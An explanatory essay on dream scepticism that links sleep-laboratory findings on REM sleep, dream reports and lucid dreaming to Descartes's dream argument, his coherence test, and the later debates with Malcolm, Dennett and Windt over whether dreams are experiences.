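# Can Science Show That People Can Tell Dreaming from Waking? Dream Scepticism and the Testing of Subjective Experience

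## What would count as showing that people can tell dreaming from waking?

A dream is an experience during sleep, usually of being in a scene where things happen. "Experience" here means any state that there is something it is like to be in, such as seeing red or feeling afraid. Dreamers usually think they are awake and realise they were dreaming only when they wake up. Since antiquity, philosophers have asked how anyone who feels awake can know that they are, given that sleepers are so often wrong about it. Dream scepticism is the view that nobody can know this, and that nobody can therefore know whether things are as they appear to the senses. René Descartes gave the argument for this view its most famous form in 1641.

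The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) describes two forms of the doubt. Someone with the Now Dreaming Doubt may accept that they have often been awake but still wonder whether they are awake now. The Always Dreaming Doubt is that they may never have been awake.

For most of its history, the question belonged only to philosophy. Sleep laboratories took up part of it after the 1950s, when researchers learned to follow a night's sleep from electrical recordings. They addressed it more directly from the 1970s, when some sleepers signalled during a dream that they knew they were dreaming. Whether these results answer the philosophers depends on what counts as "telling dreaming from waking", which the everyday phrase leaves unclear.

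### How laboratories follow sleep

A night's sleep has four to six cycles of about 90 minutes each, according to StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work. A cycle consists of three stages of NREM (non-rapid-eye-movement) sleep, numbered N1 to N3 from lightest to deepest, followed by REM (rapid-eye-movement) sleep. The first REM period lasts about ten minutes, and the last can be an hour long.

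To tell sleep stages apart, technicians simultaneously record brain waves through electrodes on the scalp (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), eye movements (EOG) and muscle tone (EMG). This combined recording is called polysomnography. A scorer then divides the night into 30-second epochs and gives each one a stage. If an epoch contains two stages, the scorer chooses the one that fills most of it, following the rule in *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice*.

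The marks of each stage in the table below follow *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025), which pooled studies in which researchers woke sleepers and asked what they had been experiencing. The last column gives the paper's results for 1,550 awakenings. The shares of the night come from StatPearls.

| Stage | Share of sleep | Brain waves | Eyes | Muscle tone | Awakenings with a recalled experience |
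|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 5% | slowing | slow rolling | reduced | 88% |
| N2 | 45% | short bursts (spindles) and single large waves (K-complexes) | still | lower | 56% |
| N3 | 25% | large slow waves | still | minimal | 48% |
| REM | 25% | fast and shallow, much as in waking | rapid movements | slack | 81% |

REM sleep is hard to distinguish from waking in sleep recordings because the brain waves look much like those of a person lying awake. Scorers tell the two apart largely by the slack muscles of REM sleep. This paralysis spares the eyes and the diaphragm, which is why a dreamer can signal with eye movements.

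People score sleep stages by judgement, and they don't always agree. Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023), in *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, had ten experienced scorers from seven sleep centres score the same 50 overnight recordings. All ten chose the same stage for 48% of the epochs. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for REM sleep and 0.76 for wakefulness, but only 0.41 for N1, the stage that borders on waking. Wong and colleagues also warn that their data include epochs scored as waking from the recording although the person reports having been asleep. So even whether somebody was asleep, which one would like to check everything else against, is slightly uncertain near the boundary between sleep and waking.

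### What sleepers report when someone wakes them

The first sleep researchers to wake people systematically thought REM sleep was the dreaming stage. In an early large study, dream reports followed 80% of awakenings from REM sleep and 7% from NREM sleep. The gap shrank when researchers stopped asking only "What were you dreaming?" and began asking what had been going through the sleeper's mind, because people then also reported thoughts and faint images. *A review of mentation in REM and NREM sleep* (Nielsen, 2000) covered half a century of results. Across 35 studies, people reported some experience after an average of 81.9% of REM awakenings and 43% of NREM awakenings. The NREM figure had risen to around 60% by the 1990s and has stayed there. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025) reviewed 69 studies published since 2000 and found recalled experiences after 83.4% of REM and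 59.5% of NREM awakenings.

These percentages count reports, and the number of reports depends on how the experimenter wakes people. In Stucky's analysis, sleepers recalled an experience about ten percentage points more often when they were woken by someone calling their name than by an alarm or a tone. Any dream was over before the alarm rang, so some of the people who reported nothing had presumably forgotten. Others wake sure that they dreamt but unable to say what, which researchers call a white dream. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that no dream took place.

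Researchers also disagree about what counts as a dream. *Natural Kinds of Sleep Experience* describes one camp that calls any experience in sleep a dream and another that keeps the word for immersive scenes with a self at the centre. Reports from REM sleep tend to be vivid and story-like, while those from NREM sleep are more often plain and thought-like. Immersive scenes matter most for the sceptical problem, because a stray thought in N2 sleep is unlikely to convince anyone that they are in a particular place. But immersive scenes also occur outside REM sleep, and in 17% of the REM awakenings that Wong and colleagues tabulate, people had no sense of having experienced anything. A recording of REM sleep therefore makes a dream likely but doesn't establish that one occurred.

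### Lucid and non-lucid dreams

A lucid dream is a dream in which the dreamer knows that they are dreaming. All other dreams are non-lucid. The term dates to Frederik van Eeden in 1913, though Aristotle had already noticed the phenomenon. Horton (2020), in *Key Concepts in Dream Research*, explains that awareness defines lucid dreaming and that control over the dream is an additional, rarer skill, although many people assume that lucid dreamers control their dreams. She argues that in most sleep experiences people cannot tell that their own minds are producing what they experience, so dreams feel real.

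About half of people report having had at least one lucid dream, but few have them regularly. In *Virtual reality as a metacognitive training tool for lucid dreaming*, Signorelli, Tormen and colleagues (2026) followed 38 people with little experience of lucid dreaming through five weeks of training meant to produce it. Of the 873 dreams they recalled, 12 were lucid, and the dreamers said "maybe" when asked about another 29.

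Those 29 illustrate how blurred the line is between the two kinds of dream. In *Is lucid dreamless sleep really lucid?*, Alcaraz-Sánchez discusses pre-lucid dreams, in which the dreamer wonders whether this is a dream, or notices that something is off, but never concludes that it is a dream. She also describes dreamers who do reach that conclusion but still treat a dream character as a real person. Non-lucid dreamers can also reflect and reason, so thinking carefully about one's situation doesn't guarantee getting it right. In a false awakening, someone dreams of waking up and concludes that the dream is over while still in it.

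### Three abilities under one phrase

"People can tell dreaming from waking" might mean that dreamers can recognise that they are dreaming, that people who are awake can recognise that they are awake, or that an observer can recognise either state in someone else. Each ability requires different evidence, and having one doesn't guarantee having the others.

A technician watching the recordings of a woman in REM sleep may have no doubt that she is asleep. If the woman is dreaming that she is late for work, the technician's certainty doesn't help her recognise that she is dreaming. If she has a lucid dream the following night, that one good case is enough to show that she can recognise a dream at least sometimes. It doesn't show how often she fails to, and it doesn't obviously bear on whether she knows at breakfast that she is awake.

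The observer has to tell a sleeper from a waking person, and a dreaming sleeper from a dreamless one. People can usually do the first without electrodes. The second is much harder, since the best available evidence is what the sleeper says afterwards.

The sceptic denies that people can recognise that they are awake, though everybody assumes they can. This ability is also the strangest to test. Almost everyone who is awake will correctly say so if asked, but this doesn't show that they can tell, because they might have given the same answer in the middle of a dream.

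### Why being right is not enough

The table illustrates this point with invented numbers. Suppose researchers could check on people 1,000 times while they are awake and 1,000 times while they are dreaming, and learn each time which state the person thinks they are in.

| Actual state | Judgement: "I am awake" | Judgement: "I am dreaming" |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 1,000 | 0 |
| Dreaming | 980 | 20 |

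The hit rate is how often people say "awake" when they are awake, here 100%. The false-alarm rate is how often they say "awake" when they are dreaming, here 98%. Every judgement in the waking row is true, so a researcher who studied only waking people would report no mistakes.

But suppose we learn only that somebody judged "I am awake", and not which row the judgement came from. The table contains 1,980 such judgements, 1,000 of them from people who were awake, so the chance that this person is awake is 50.5%. Before we learned of the judgement, it was 50%. The judgement raises the chance by only half a percentage point because, although waking people always make it, dreamers make it almost as often.

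A judgement of "awake" multiplies the starting odds that the person is awake by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 100/98, or about 1.02. Someone who was already 90% confident that the person was awake would become 90.2% confident. If the waking row stayed the same but only 2% of dreamers said "awake", the ratio would be 50, and the same judgement would raise an even chance to 98%. Waking people perform equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often dreamers say "awake".

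The judgement "I am dreaming", by contrast, is rare but always correct in the invented table, because only dreamers make it. Lucid dreams and the laboratory evidence about them concern this judgement. The sceptic's worry is about the judgement "I am awake", and a few more lucid dreams barely make that judgement more reliable. If 100 of the 1,000 dreamers were lucid instead of 20, it would still be right only 52.6% of the time. How often real dreamers and real waking people are wrong has to be measured.

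The table is simplified. The 980 includes dreamers who never ask whether they are awake and just assume it, as most do, and there is no column for those who answer "maybe". More seriously, the calculation uses only a person's judgement that they are awake. A waking person also has a steady room around them, memories of yesterday, and anything else that might distinguish waking from dreaming. Attending to these might lower the false-alarm rate, but a dreamer might find the dream just as steady. Philosophers disagree especially about whether a waking person can know they are awake by seeing the room, whatever dreamers may say. If they can, the table measures the wrong thing.

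### A general finding and a certificate for one moment

Hit rates, false-alarm rates and the finding that some sleepers know they are dreaming are all general results about many people over many occasions. Researchers can establish them with recordings and enough participants. But a person troubled by the Now Dreaming Doubt wants grounds that are available to them now and that rule out that they are dreaming at this moment.

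People can usually apply a general finding to their own case. Someone who knows a pregnancy test's error rates, for example, can use them to judge their own result. This step fails with dreaming. To apply the reassuring 100% in the table's waking row to themselves, people must already know they are awake, which is what they are trying to find out. The figure they can use without knowing that is the 50.5%.

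A better test would help, up to a point. Even if waking people always passed a check and dreamers passed it only 2% of the time, a person using it would still have to carry it out, read the result and remember what the result means, all with a mind that might be dreaming. People can dream that they have carried out a check, or that they once read about its error rate.

How much a check's occasional failures matter depends on the standard of proof. Descartes wanted certainty, and a check that fails one dreamer in fifty can't provide it. The same check may be enough for someone content with good odds. The Always Dreaming Doubt raises a further problem, because a person who has never been awake has only dreamt of the sleep laboratory and its findings.

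Much of the dispute between sleep scientists and sceptics depends on whether they want a general finding about people or a way for someone to be certain, on a particular occasion, that they are awake. A researcher's report that dreamers sometimes know they are dreaming is a general claim, which may be true or false. A sceptic does not contradict it by replying that it doesn't help someone tell whether they are dreaming now.

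## What did Descartes argue, and did his own answer succeed?

The dream argument was already ancient when Descartes published it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, one of his first readers, agreed that people have no criterion for telling dreams from waking, but was sorry to see such an original thinker "publishing this old stuff", in the words of Jonathan Bennett's modern English version of their exchange, *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (Hobbes, Descartes and Arnauld, 2006). Descartes, who thought he could resolve the doubt the argument raised, answered that he had never offered it as new, and that a medical writer has to describe a disease before explaining how to cure it.

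### Dream arguments before Descartes

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates asks the young mathematician Theaetetus how he could prove that the two of them are awake and talking rather than dreaming the conversation, and Theaetetus cannot think of a proof. According to *Dreaming, Philosophical Issues*, Socrates's point is that someone who cannot tell whether he is dreaming cannot trust his senses about the world around him. Plato groups dreams with illness and madness as conditions in which perception goes wrong, and uses them against a fairly narrow target, the proposal that knowledge is perception.

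The Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, writing at about the same time, remarked that dreamers don't know they are dreaming and may even try to interpret a dream while still in it. In his best-known story he dreams that he is a butterfly, and on waking he cannot say whether he is a man who dreamt of being a butterfly or a butterfly dreaming of being a man. He built no theory of knowledge on this. He made fun of people who are sure they are awake and sure who is a ruler and who is a herdsman. He told them they were dreaming, and added that he was dreaming too when he said so.

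The Pyrrhonists, a school of ancient Greek sceptics, set dreaming against waking, along with differences in custom and in how things look, to get people to stop judging which side is right. In one respect they went further than Descartes, who assumed that dreams deceive and that waking perception, at least in good conditions, does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dreams explains that settling a conflict between a dream and a waking perception takes an independent reason, and it is hard to see where one would come from. Someone who accepts this has no ground for preferring waking beliefs to dreamt ones.

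Around 400 AD, Augustine thought the problem was manageable because people can distinguish dreams from real perceptions when they look back on them. This works only after waking, so it doesn't help a person who is wondering whether they have woken up. In the sixteenth century, the French essayist Michel de Montaigne thought waking life was so full of reveries and illusions that dreams at night were the smaller problem.

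### The argument of the First Meditation

All these writers mentioned dreams briefly, usually alongside other kinds of error. Descartes used dreams for a specific purpose. He wanted a secure foundation for the sciences and had resolved to set aside every belief open to any doubt.

In the First Meditation, Descartes (2012, in Ian Johnston's translation) starts with the mistakes people make about things that are tiny or far away. These don't threaten the senses in general, because a closer look usually corrects them. He then picks a case where a closer look would add nothing. He is sitting by the fire in a winter robe, holding a piece of paper. He thinks only a madman would doubt this, but then remembers that he has often been convinced of it while lying undressed in bed. He protests that his eyes are open, that he is moving his hand on purpose, and that nothing in sleep is so distinct. But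 he recalls that similar thoughts have fooled him in his sleep, and he concludes that there are "no certain indicators" to tell waking from sleep.

The argument can be set out like this:

1. Looking at a piece of paper in one's hands while sitting by the fire is a best case. If the senses can make anyone certain of anything around them, they can do so here.
2. People sometimes dream of just such a scene, and believe it, while they are in bed.
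3. No feature of the experience is a certain sign that it isn't a dream.
4. So nobody can be certain, from having the experience, that they are awake.
5. Anyone who is uncertain whether they are awake is also uncertain whether the fire and the paper are there.
6. So the senses cannot make anyone certain of anything around them.

Descartes can generalise from a single example because he chooses a case where the senses seem most reliable. If he can doubt that he is holding a piece of paper, he can also doubt that he sees a tower on the horizon. Almost everyone accepts that people dream of such things, though a few philosophers deny that dreams are experiences at all.

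Descartes's claim that experience contains no certain sign that one is awake is harder to defend. His evidence is that he remembers being fooled by dreams, which shows that sleepers miss any difference there may be. It doesn't follow that a waking person must miss it too, and many modern replies start from this gap in the argument.

The argument also depends heavily on the word "certain". A reader who, unlike Descartes, is satisfied with good evidence can accept the first three lines and still be confident that the fire is there.

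### Two doubts and what each of them needs

Lex Newman's *Descartes' Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces both the Now Dreaming Doubt and the Always Dreaming Doubt to one premise, which he calls the Similarity Thesis. It holds that the most lifelike experiences people take for dreams are similar in quality to the ones they take for waking. On a strong reading, some dreams still seem that way after the dreamer wakes up, while on a weak reading they seem that way only during the dream. Descartes's wording suggests the strong reading, but the weak one serves the sceptic equally well. In an earlier version of the entry, Newman argued that it is enough if one can conceive of a dream that would seem as real as the present moment. Even a person who never remembers a lifelike dream can grant that.

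The Now Dreaming Doubt requires only Descartes's demand for certainty and the thesis that a dream could seem just like waking experience. If the thesis is true, then for all one knows, one is dreaming now.

The Always Dreaming Doubt needs an extra premise. Any ticket in a lottery might win the only prize, but they can't all win it. Similarly, "any of my experiences might be a dream" does not imply "all of them might be". The extra premise concerns where experiences come from. When Descartes dreams of a fire, his mind produces the fire without help from anything outside it. He is never aware of the process that produces his waking experiences, so he asks how he knows that it is any different. Perhaps some faculty he hasn't discovered produces both his dreams and his waking experiences. In that case there may be no outside world, even if he is "awake" in the everyday sense of not being asleep.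 Newman finds this doubt in the Third and Sixth Meditations, though he admits that his is not the standard reading.

An old objection is that the argument undermines itself. To say that dreams resemble waking experiences, Descartes must already have sorted his experiences into the two kinds, yet he concludes that nobody can do this reliably. Newman replies that Descartes only compares experiences he has *thought* he was having while awake with ones he can *think of* himself as having while asleep. This comparison requires him to have sorted his experiences, as everybody does, but not to have sorted them correctly.

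Pierre Bourdin, a Jesuit critic, similarly asked how Descartes could assert that he sometimes dreams if he doubted everything. Descartes printed Bourdin's text with replies in the second edition of his *Meditations* (1642). He wrote that he had asserted nothing in the First Meditation and had only put forward doubts. He argued that a reason for doubting can itself be doubtful and still count, as long as nobody has found a certain reason to dismiss it. This is a fair answer from someone who wants to find out which of his beliefs are beyond doubt, but it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to show that we probably are dreaming.

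### What a dreamer can still be sure of

Descartes thought that dreams put only some beliefs in doubt. He compares dreams to paintings. A painter who invents a satyr combines parts of real animals, and even a painter who invented something wholly new would have to use real colours. Dreams, he suggests, must likewise draw on some simple ingredients, such as shape, number, place and time. Physics, astronomy and medicine become doubtful because they deal with complicated things that might exist only in the dream. Arithmetic and geometry hardly depend on whether their objects exist, so two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep.

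He then looks for a doubt that reaches arithmetic as well. An all-powerful God could have made it so that there is no earth or sky, and so that Descartes goes wrong every time he adds two and three. A good God might not do this, but God evidently allows people to be wrong sometimes. Denying that such a God exists doesn't remove the doubt, because the weaker the cause of Descartes's existence, the more likely his mind is to be defective. To keep these doubts in mind, he imagines a powerful and malicious demon, the "evil genius", who is trying to deceive him.

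The demon hypothesis casts doubt on more beliefs than dreaming does, but dreaming really happens, and people wake from false beliefs every morning. Descartes finds that one belief survives both doubts, namely that he exists as long as he is thinking. He adds that even if he is asleep and there is no fire, he certainly seems to see light and feel heat.

The demon also makes the doubt harder to answer, because a mark of waking is no use if the mind judging it is unreliable. Descartes therefore tries to prove that God exists and is no deceiver, and that whatever he perceives "clearly and distinctly", as he does a simple sum, is true. Antoine Arnauld, in the Fourth Objections, and many readers since have suspected that this argument is circular, because Descartes seems to rely on clear and distinct perceptions to prove that God exists, and on God to show that he can rely on them. Scholars still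 disagree about whether he escapes this objection.

### The test in the Sixth Meditation

Descartes returns to the problem of dreaming only in the last paragraph of the *Meditations*. By then he has argued that physical things exist, on the grounds that God gave him a strong inclination to believe in them and no way to discover the error if he was wrong. Newman points out that this conclusion still leaves open whether he is awake.

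In that paragraph Descartes takes back what he said by the fire. He now notices that dreaming and waking differ greatly, because memory never joins dreams to the rest of life as it joins waking events to one another. If a man suddenly appeared and then vanished, and Descartes could not tell where the man had come from or gone, Descartes would reasonably think he had seen a phantom. But when he can tell where a thing came from, where it is and when it appeared, and can connect it with the rest of his life without a break, he is certain that he is awake. Philosophers call this way of telling the two apart the coherence test.

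Suppose a woman is sitting at her kitchen table. She remembers getting up at seven and buying the bread yesterday, and the kettle is where she left it. She can trace the history of everything around her. If instead she were on a ship with a friend from primary school and couldn't say how she had got there, then by Descartes's test she should suspect that she was dreaming. He adds that she should consult several senses, her memory and her understanding, and check whether any of them contradicts the others.

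The passage can be read in two ways. The continuity might be enough by itself to show that someone is awake, in which case anyone could use the test, whatever they believed about God. Or it might be enough only because God is not a deceiver and would not let a careful check go wrong. Newman defends the second reading, and the text supports him, since Descartes ends by invoking God. On this view, people cannot be wrong when they have a natural inclination to believe something and God has given them no faculty that could correct the belief. They use the check to find out whether any of their faculties contradicts it.

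### The objections of Hobbes and Bourdin

Hobbes asked Descartes whether someone who wonders in a dream if he is dreaming could also dream that the scene fits a long series of past events. If so, he would pass Descartes's test while asleep.

Descartes replies that a dreamer cannot really connect his dream with past events, though he may dream that he does, and that he will easily see his mistake when he wakes.

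The distinction is sound, since dreaming of paying a bill leaves the bill unpaid. But people who apply the test want to know whether they are really applying it or only dreaming that they are. Appealing to waking up doesn't solve this problem, because it helps the dreamer the next morning but not during the night, when he is relying on the test. Recognising the mistake "on waking" also involves judging that one is now awake, and people make the same judgement in false awakenings.

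Newman offers a more generous reading, based on what Descartes told another of his critics, Pierre Gassendi. Descartes said that we need only the intellect to be aware that we are dreaming, and he seems to have thought that sleepers can still use it. If that is right, a dreamer who takes his dream for waking could in principle have corrected himself, and God is not to blame for the error. This reading makes Descartes consistent, but it doesn't give the woman in the kitchen what she wanted, because her certainty now depends on having used her intellect properly, and a dreamer may be equally convinced of having done so. It does turn part of the dispute into a question that researchers could later investigate, namely whether sleepers can work out that they are asleep.

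Bourdin challenged Descartes's appeal to clear and distinct perception. He said that dreamers and mad people feel certain of absurd things, so what seems certain to someone who may be dreaming need not be certain. Descartes answered that whatever anyone really perceives clearly and distinctly is true, even if they are asleep or delirious, but that only prudent people can tell real clarity from apparent clarity. He had replied to Hobbes in much the same way. In both replies he distinguishes real success from apparent success, but he doesn't explain how a person who might be dreaming can tell which they have.

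Only God is left to guarantee the coherence test, and Hobbes questioned that guarantee too. He argued that a good God might deceive people for their benefit, as doctors deceive patients and fathers deceive children. Other critics suggested that God might keep up a permanent illusion of an outside world to humble or punish people. Descartes told Hobbes that he didn't need to claim that people are never deceived, only to exclude errors that would show that God intended to deceive. This may satisfy a reader who accepts his proof of God and his view of what God's goodness rules out. For anyone else, the coherence test is a mark of waking without a guarantee. Descartes almost conceded this when he granted to Hobbes that an atheist can infer from memory that he is awake, but cannot know for sure that the inference is good enough.

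### Coherence without a guarantee

Later philosophers kept the test but made weaker claims for it. Hobbes himself did so in *Leviathan* in 1651. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming*, he held that dreamers are too caught up in the absurdity of their dreams to notice their state, while people who are awake can tell because the absurdity has gone. John Locke proposed pain as a different mark. Each proposal is an attempt to find an experience that only waking people can have, because one example would make the Similarity Thesis false for as long as the experience lasted. Coherence doesn't seem to be such an experience because, as the encyclopedia points out, a dream could fit the course of one's life.

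In the 1680s, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that the best mark of real phenomena, as opposed to imaginary ones, was success in predicting later experiences from earlier ones. He conceded that this gives high probability but not proof. He added that even if all of life were a dream, he would call it real enough, provided it never misled anyone who reasoned well. Immanuel Kant held in the *Prolegomena* of 1783 that we distinguish true perceptions from dreams by whether the images connect, according to rules, in a single experience of objects, since the quality of the images is the same in both.

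Both ideas considerably weaken the Always Dreaming Doubt, since Leibniz was willing to call a perfectly orderly lifelong dream real. They do less against the Now Dreaming Doubt, because a person in an ordinary, disorderly dream can still believe that everything is connecting as it should.

The test works well in everyday life, and people apply it without thinking when they wake up confused in a hotel room and remember the journey. Descartes admitted that there is often no time for the full check. Newman observes that it is then prudent to assume one is awake. Wrongly assuming this is normally harmless, but someone who wrongly assumes that they are dreaming might step off a roof.

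### How incoherent are dreams?

How well the test works depends on what dreams are like, and Descartes makes two claims about them that are in tension. In the First Meditation, when he doubts that he is sitting by the fire, he needs only some dreams to be ordinary enough to pass for waking life. But in the Sixth Meditation he says that memory *never* links dreams to the rest of life.

Dream researchers have studied something close to his second claim, which they call bizarreness. The term covers impossible or out-of-place things and sudden changes of scene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a content analysis by Antti Revonsuo and Christina Salmivalli (1995) supports Descartes's remark that dreams are often disjointed, and many people think bizarreness is a distinctive and pervasive feature of dreaming. Melanie Rosen (2018) and Manuela Kirberg (2022) have criticised that assumption.

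Even if most dreams are bizarre, this supports the coherence test only as a rule of thumb, because some may be ordinary. Bizarreness is also not quite the same as incoherence. A dream of one's own kitchen on a normal morning may contain nothing strange and still have no connection with the day before. Descartes's dream of sitting by the fire is an ordinary dream of this kind.

Researchers usually judge how strange a dream was from a report the dreamer gives after waking. These reports are good evidence for Augustine's claim that people can tell dreams from waking life in retrospect. They are little evidence of whether the dreamer found anything odd at the time, because people often accept things in a dream that astonish them after they wake.

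Suppose, for illustration, that 90 dreams in 100 contain a glaring break with the rest of the dreamer's life, and that dreamers notice one break in ten. Then 81 dreams pass the test because the dreamer misses the break, and another 10 pass because they contain no break. If waking people always pass, and the chance of being awake starts at 50%, passing raises it to only 52%. If dreamers noticed nine breaks in ten, 19 dreams would pass and the chance would rise to 84%. Even if they noticed every break, the 10 dreams without one would still pass, and the chance would be 91%.

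## Are dreams experiences during sleep, and can a report on waking show it?

Descartes's argument assumes that sleepers have experiences. He remembers lying in bed convinced that he was sitting by the fire. If sleepers have no experiences, he was never convinced of this while asleep, and no dreamer has ever taken a dream for waking life. Anyone having an experience, such as seeming to see a fire, would then have to be awake, which would answer Descartes's doubt.

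Almost everyone thinks that sleepers have experiences, and the main evidence is what people say when they wake up. The philosophers Norman Malcolm and Daniel Dennett denied that dream reports can show this. Malcolm argued in the 1950s that the idea of an experience during sound sleep makes no sense, and Dennett argued in 1976 that people may wake with memories of experiences they never had. Few philosophers follow either of them today, but the question they raised about how far to trust dream reports is still open.

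### Malcolm on the word "dream"

Malcolm answered Descartes in a 1956 article and extended the argument in his book *Dreaming* (1959). He agreed that people dream but denied that dreaming consists of thoughts, feelings or sensations they have while asleep.

Malcolm took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that the criteria by which people apply a word settle what it means. A man who burns his hand cries out and pulls it back, so other people have grounds at the time for saying he is in pain, and they can check his later remark that it hurt. A sleeper's behaviour gives no comparable grounds for saying that she is dreaming. If she talks or walks about, Malcolm counts her as partly awake. For him, the only criterion for saying that she dreamt is that she wakes up and tells a dream.

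So her report can't be wrong about whether she dreamt, because having dreamt amounts to sincerely telling a dream. But it is no evidence that she experienced anything in the night. Windt (2013), in *Reporting dream experience*, quotes Malcolm's comparison with climbing. Someone who climbs a mountain in a dream doesn't climb one in his sleep, and Malcolm thought that, likewise, someone who has thoughts and feelings in a dream doesn't thereby have them in his sleep.

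Malcolm also argued that nobody can judge that they are asleep. Rosen (2013) reconstructs the argument in *What I make up when I wake up*. Saying "I am asleep" aloud refutes it, because anyone who answers the question "Are you asleep?" is awake. To judge it silently, a person must have learned which state the words describe. People learn this from others who can correct them, which can't happen during sound sleep. Malcolm concluded that Descartes's dreamer, who wrongly thinks he is awake, cannot exist, and wrote that to a person who is sound asleep, "things cannot even seem".

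By 1959 Malcolm's main target was sleep laboratory research. William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman had reported in 1957 that dream reports were associated with REM sleep, and they proposed using REM sleep to work out when people dream and for how long. Malcolm objected that this replaces the old criterion for dreaming, the report on waking, with a new one and so changes what the word means. If a man wakes after twenty minutes of REM sleep and says that he didn't dream, researchers may conclude that he dreamt and forgot. By Malcolm's criterion he didn't dream, and researchers who insist that he did are using the word for something else.

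### The replies to Malcolm

Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor (1965) rejected the demand for strict criteria. They wrote that people justify their claims by "the simplicity, plausibility, and predictive adequacy of an explanatory system as a whole". Astronomers believed in Neptune before anyone had seen it, because an unseen planet explained the path of Uranus. In the same way, scientists may suppose that sleepers have experiences if this is the best explanation of what sleepers do and later say. This approach is also compatible with A. J. Ayer's (1960) view that a sleeper's behaviour and bodily changes can help to verify a dream report.

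Hilary Putnam (1962) disputed the charge that laboratory research had changed the meaning of "dream". He argued that a lexicographer would notice that a pediatrician has to be a doctor, but would find no such link in the language between dreams and waking impressions. Malcolm had claimed to see a connection of meaning that ordinary speakers and dictionary writers miss, and Putnam denied that any such connections exist. He held that a sentence makes sense if people can use it in coherent talk and paraphrase it, as they easily can with "I was frightened in my sleep".

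Thomas Nagel (1959) replied that even if Malcolm is right about the word "experience", he has only described how people use it. Something may still go on in dreamers' minds, whatever we call it. This is the strongest objection because it doesn't depend on a rival theory of meaning. It also undermines Malcolm's answer to Descartes. If "sound asleep" means that a person experiences nothing, nobody who is sound asleep is deceived. But the sceptic can ask whether people spend their nights sound asleep in that sense, or in another state in which they lie still and seem to be sitting by a fire.

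Sleep scientists don't use Malcolm's definition. Rosen gives the example of REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which the muscles fail to go slack during REM sleep. People with the disorder may throw punches in their sleep and later report that they were dreaming of a fight. Malcolm would have to call them partly awake, although sleep scientists score their recordings as sleep by the usual rules.

### Dennett's cassette theory

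In 1861 the French scholar Alfred Maury described a long dream about the French Revolution that ended with his execution at the guillotine. He woke to find that his headboard had fallen on his neck. The blow presumably caused the execution scene, but the earlier events of the dream had led up to it. Maury therefore concluded that the whole dream had arisen at the moment of waking.

Dennett collected similar cases in *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976). In one experiment, researchers dripped water on a sleeper's back. He reported dreaming that he was singing in an opera when water struck the soprano, and that he ran to her, bent down and felt it dripping on his own back. If dreams unfold during sleep, such dreamers appear to know what is coming. Dennett admitted that most of these cases were anecdotes, but he thought there were too many to be coincidence.

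On the ordinary view of dreaming, the brain composes a story, presents it to the sleeper as an experience and stores a memory of that experience. His cassette theory leaves out the experience. During REM sleep the brain composes stories without any consciousness, and when the sleeper wakes it inserts one of them into memory, like a cassette into a recorder. It keeps a stock of stories with various endings, and the headboard triggers the one with the guillotine. On this theory people consciously remember dreams but never experienced them while asleep.

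No report can decide between the view that we experience dreams during sleep and the view that we acquire dream memories only on waking. A woman who wakes and describes a wedding will be just as sincere, and her memory just as vivid, on either view. If both views make her report equally likely, it doesn't change the odds between them, and neither would a thousand such reports.

Malcolm thought there was no further question to ask. Dennett thought there was, and that it would be settled "only by the triumph of a good empirical theory over rival empirical theories". He said there would be good reason to count dreams as experiences if most of the brain areas that govern waking activity were at work in dreaming sleep and only the body was more or less shut down, and good reason to deny it if those areas were largely idle.

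Researchers have since found much of the evidence Dennett asked for. In REM sleep the body is paralysed while visual and emotional areas of the brain are highly active, though some areas involved in reasoning are quieter. Lucid dreamers have signalled with their eyes while dreaming and timed their dreamt actions, which is hard to explain if nobody experiences anything until waking. Yet Windt shows that a defender of the cassette theory can reply that the brain activity may be the unconscious composing of stories, and that even if the eye signals prove lucid dreams are experiences, ordinary dreams may not be. She concludes that once researchers refuse to count reports as evidence, no finding can rule the theory out, and that Dennett was therefore wrong to call the question empirical.

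Maury's guillotine dream can be explained without the cassette theory. Rosen suggests that the waking mind rearranges dreams, so Maury may have dreamt of a crowd, felt the blow as a blade, and added the journey to the scaffold only when he recalled the dream. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *A retroselection theory of dreams*, proposed that many storylines run in parallel during sleep, none of them "the" dream, and that on waking the sleeper selects one and builds it up backwards. Her theory allows for both dreams that take time and dreams made up on waking. Both proposals explain the timing without assuming that the dreamer knew the blow was coming. Another explanation that avoids this assumption is that the dream's story was loose enough to include whatever happened to the sleeper.

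Dennett later argued that the difficulty extends to waking life. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he compared two sources of false memory to two ways of falsifying history. A memory may be revised after the experience, as the archives are rewritten in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, or the experience itself may be false, like one of Stalin's show trials. Dennett claimed that this difference disappears over a fraction of a second, because there is no experience apart from its effects on memory and action. Anyone who accepts this has no special reason to distrust dreams, but has also given up the idea that an experience might have been quite different from what all its effects indicate.

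### Trusting reports as the best explanation

Windt thinks the search for independent proof of dream reports is a mistake, and that the right defence is an inference to the best explanation. This is the standard Chihara and Fodor had applied to claims in general. In outline:

1. People wake up and report vivid experiences, which is surprising.
2. If they had those experiences while they slept, the reports would be just what one would expect.
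3. No rival hypothesis explains the reports as well.
4. So they had those experiences.

The answer depends on the third line of argument. Windt argues that the ordinary view is simpler, because the cassette theory needs a special way of forming memories that works only for dreams. The ordinary view also explains why the brain activity before a report of seeing something resembles the activity of waking sight. It fits the evidence from patients too. Some people stop dreaming without losing their memory, and some people with amnesia report images at the onset of sleep much like those of healthy people. Windt argues that these findings would be hard to explain if dreams were only implanted memories.

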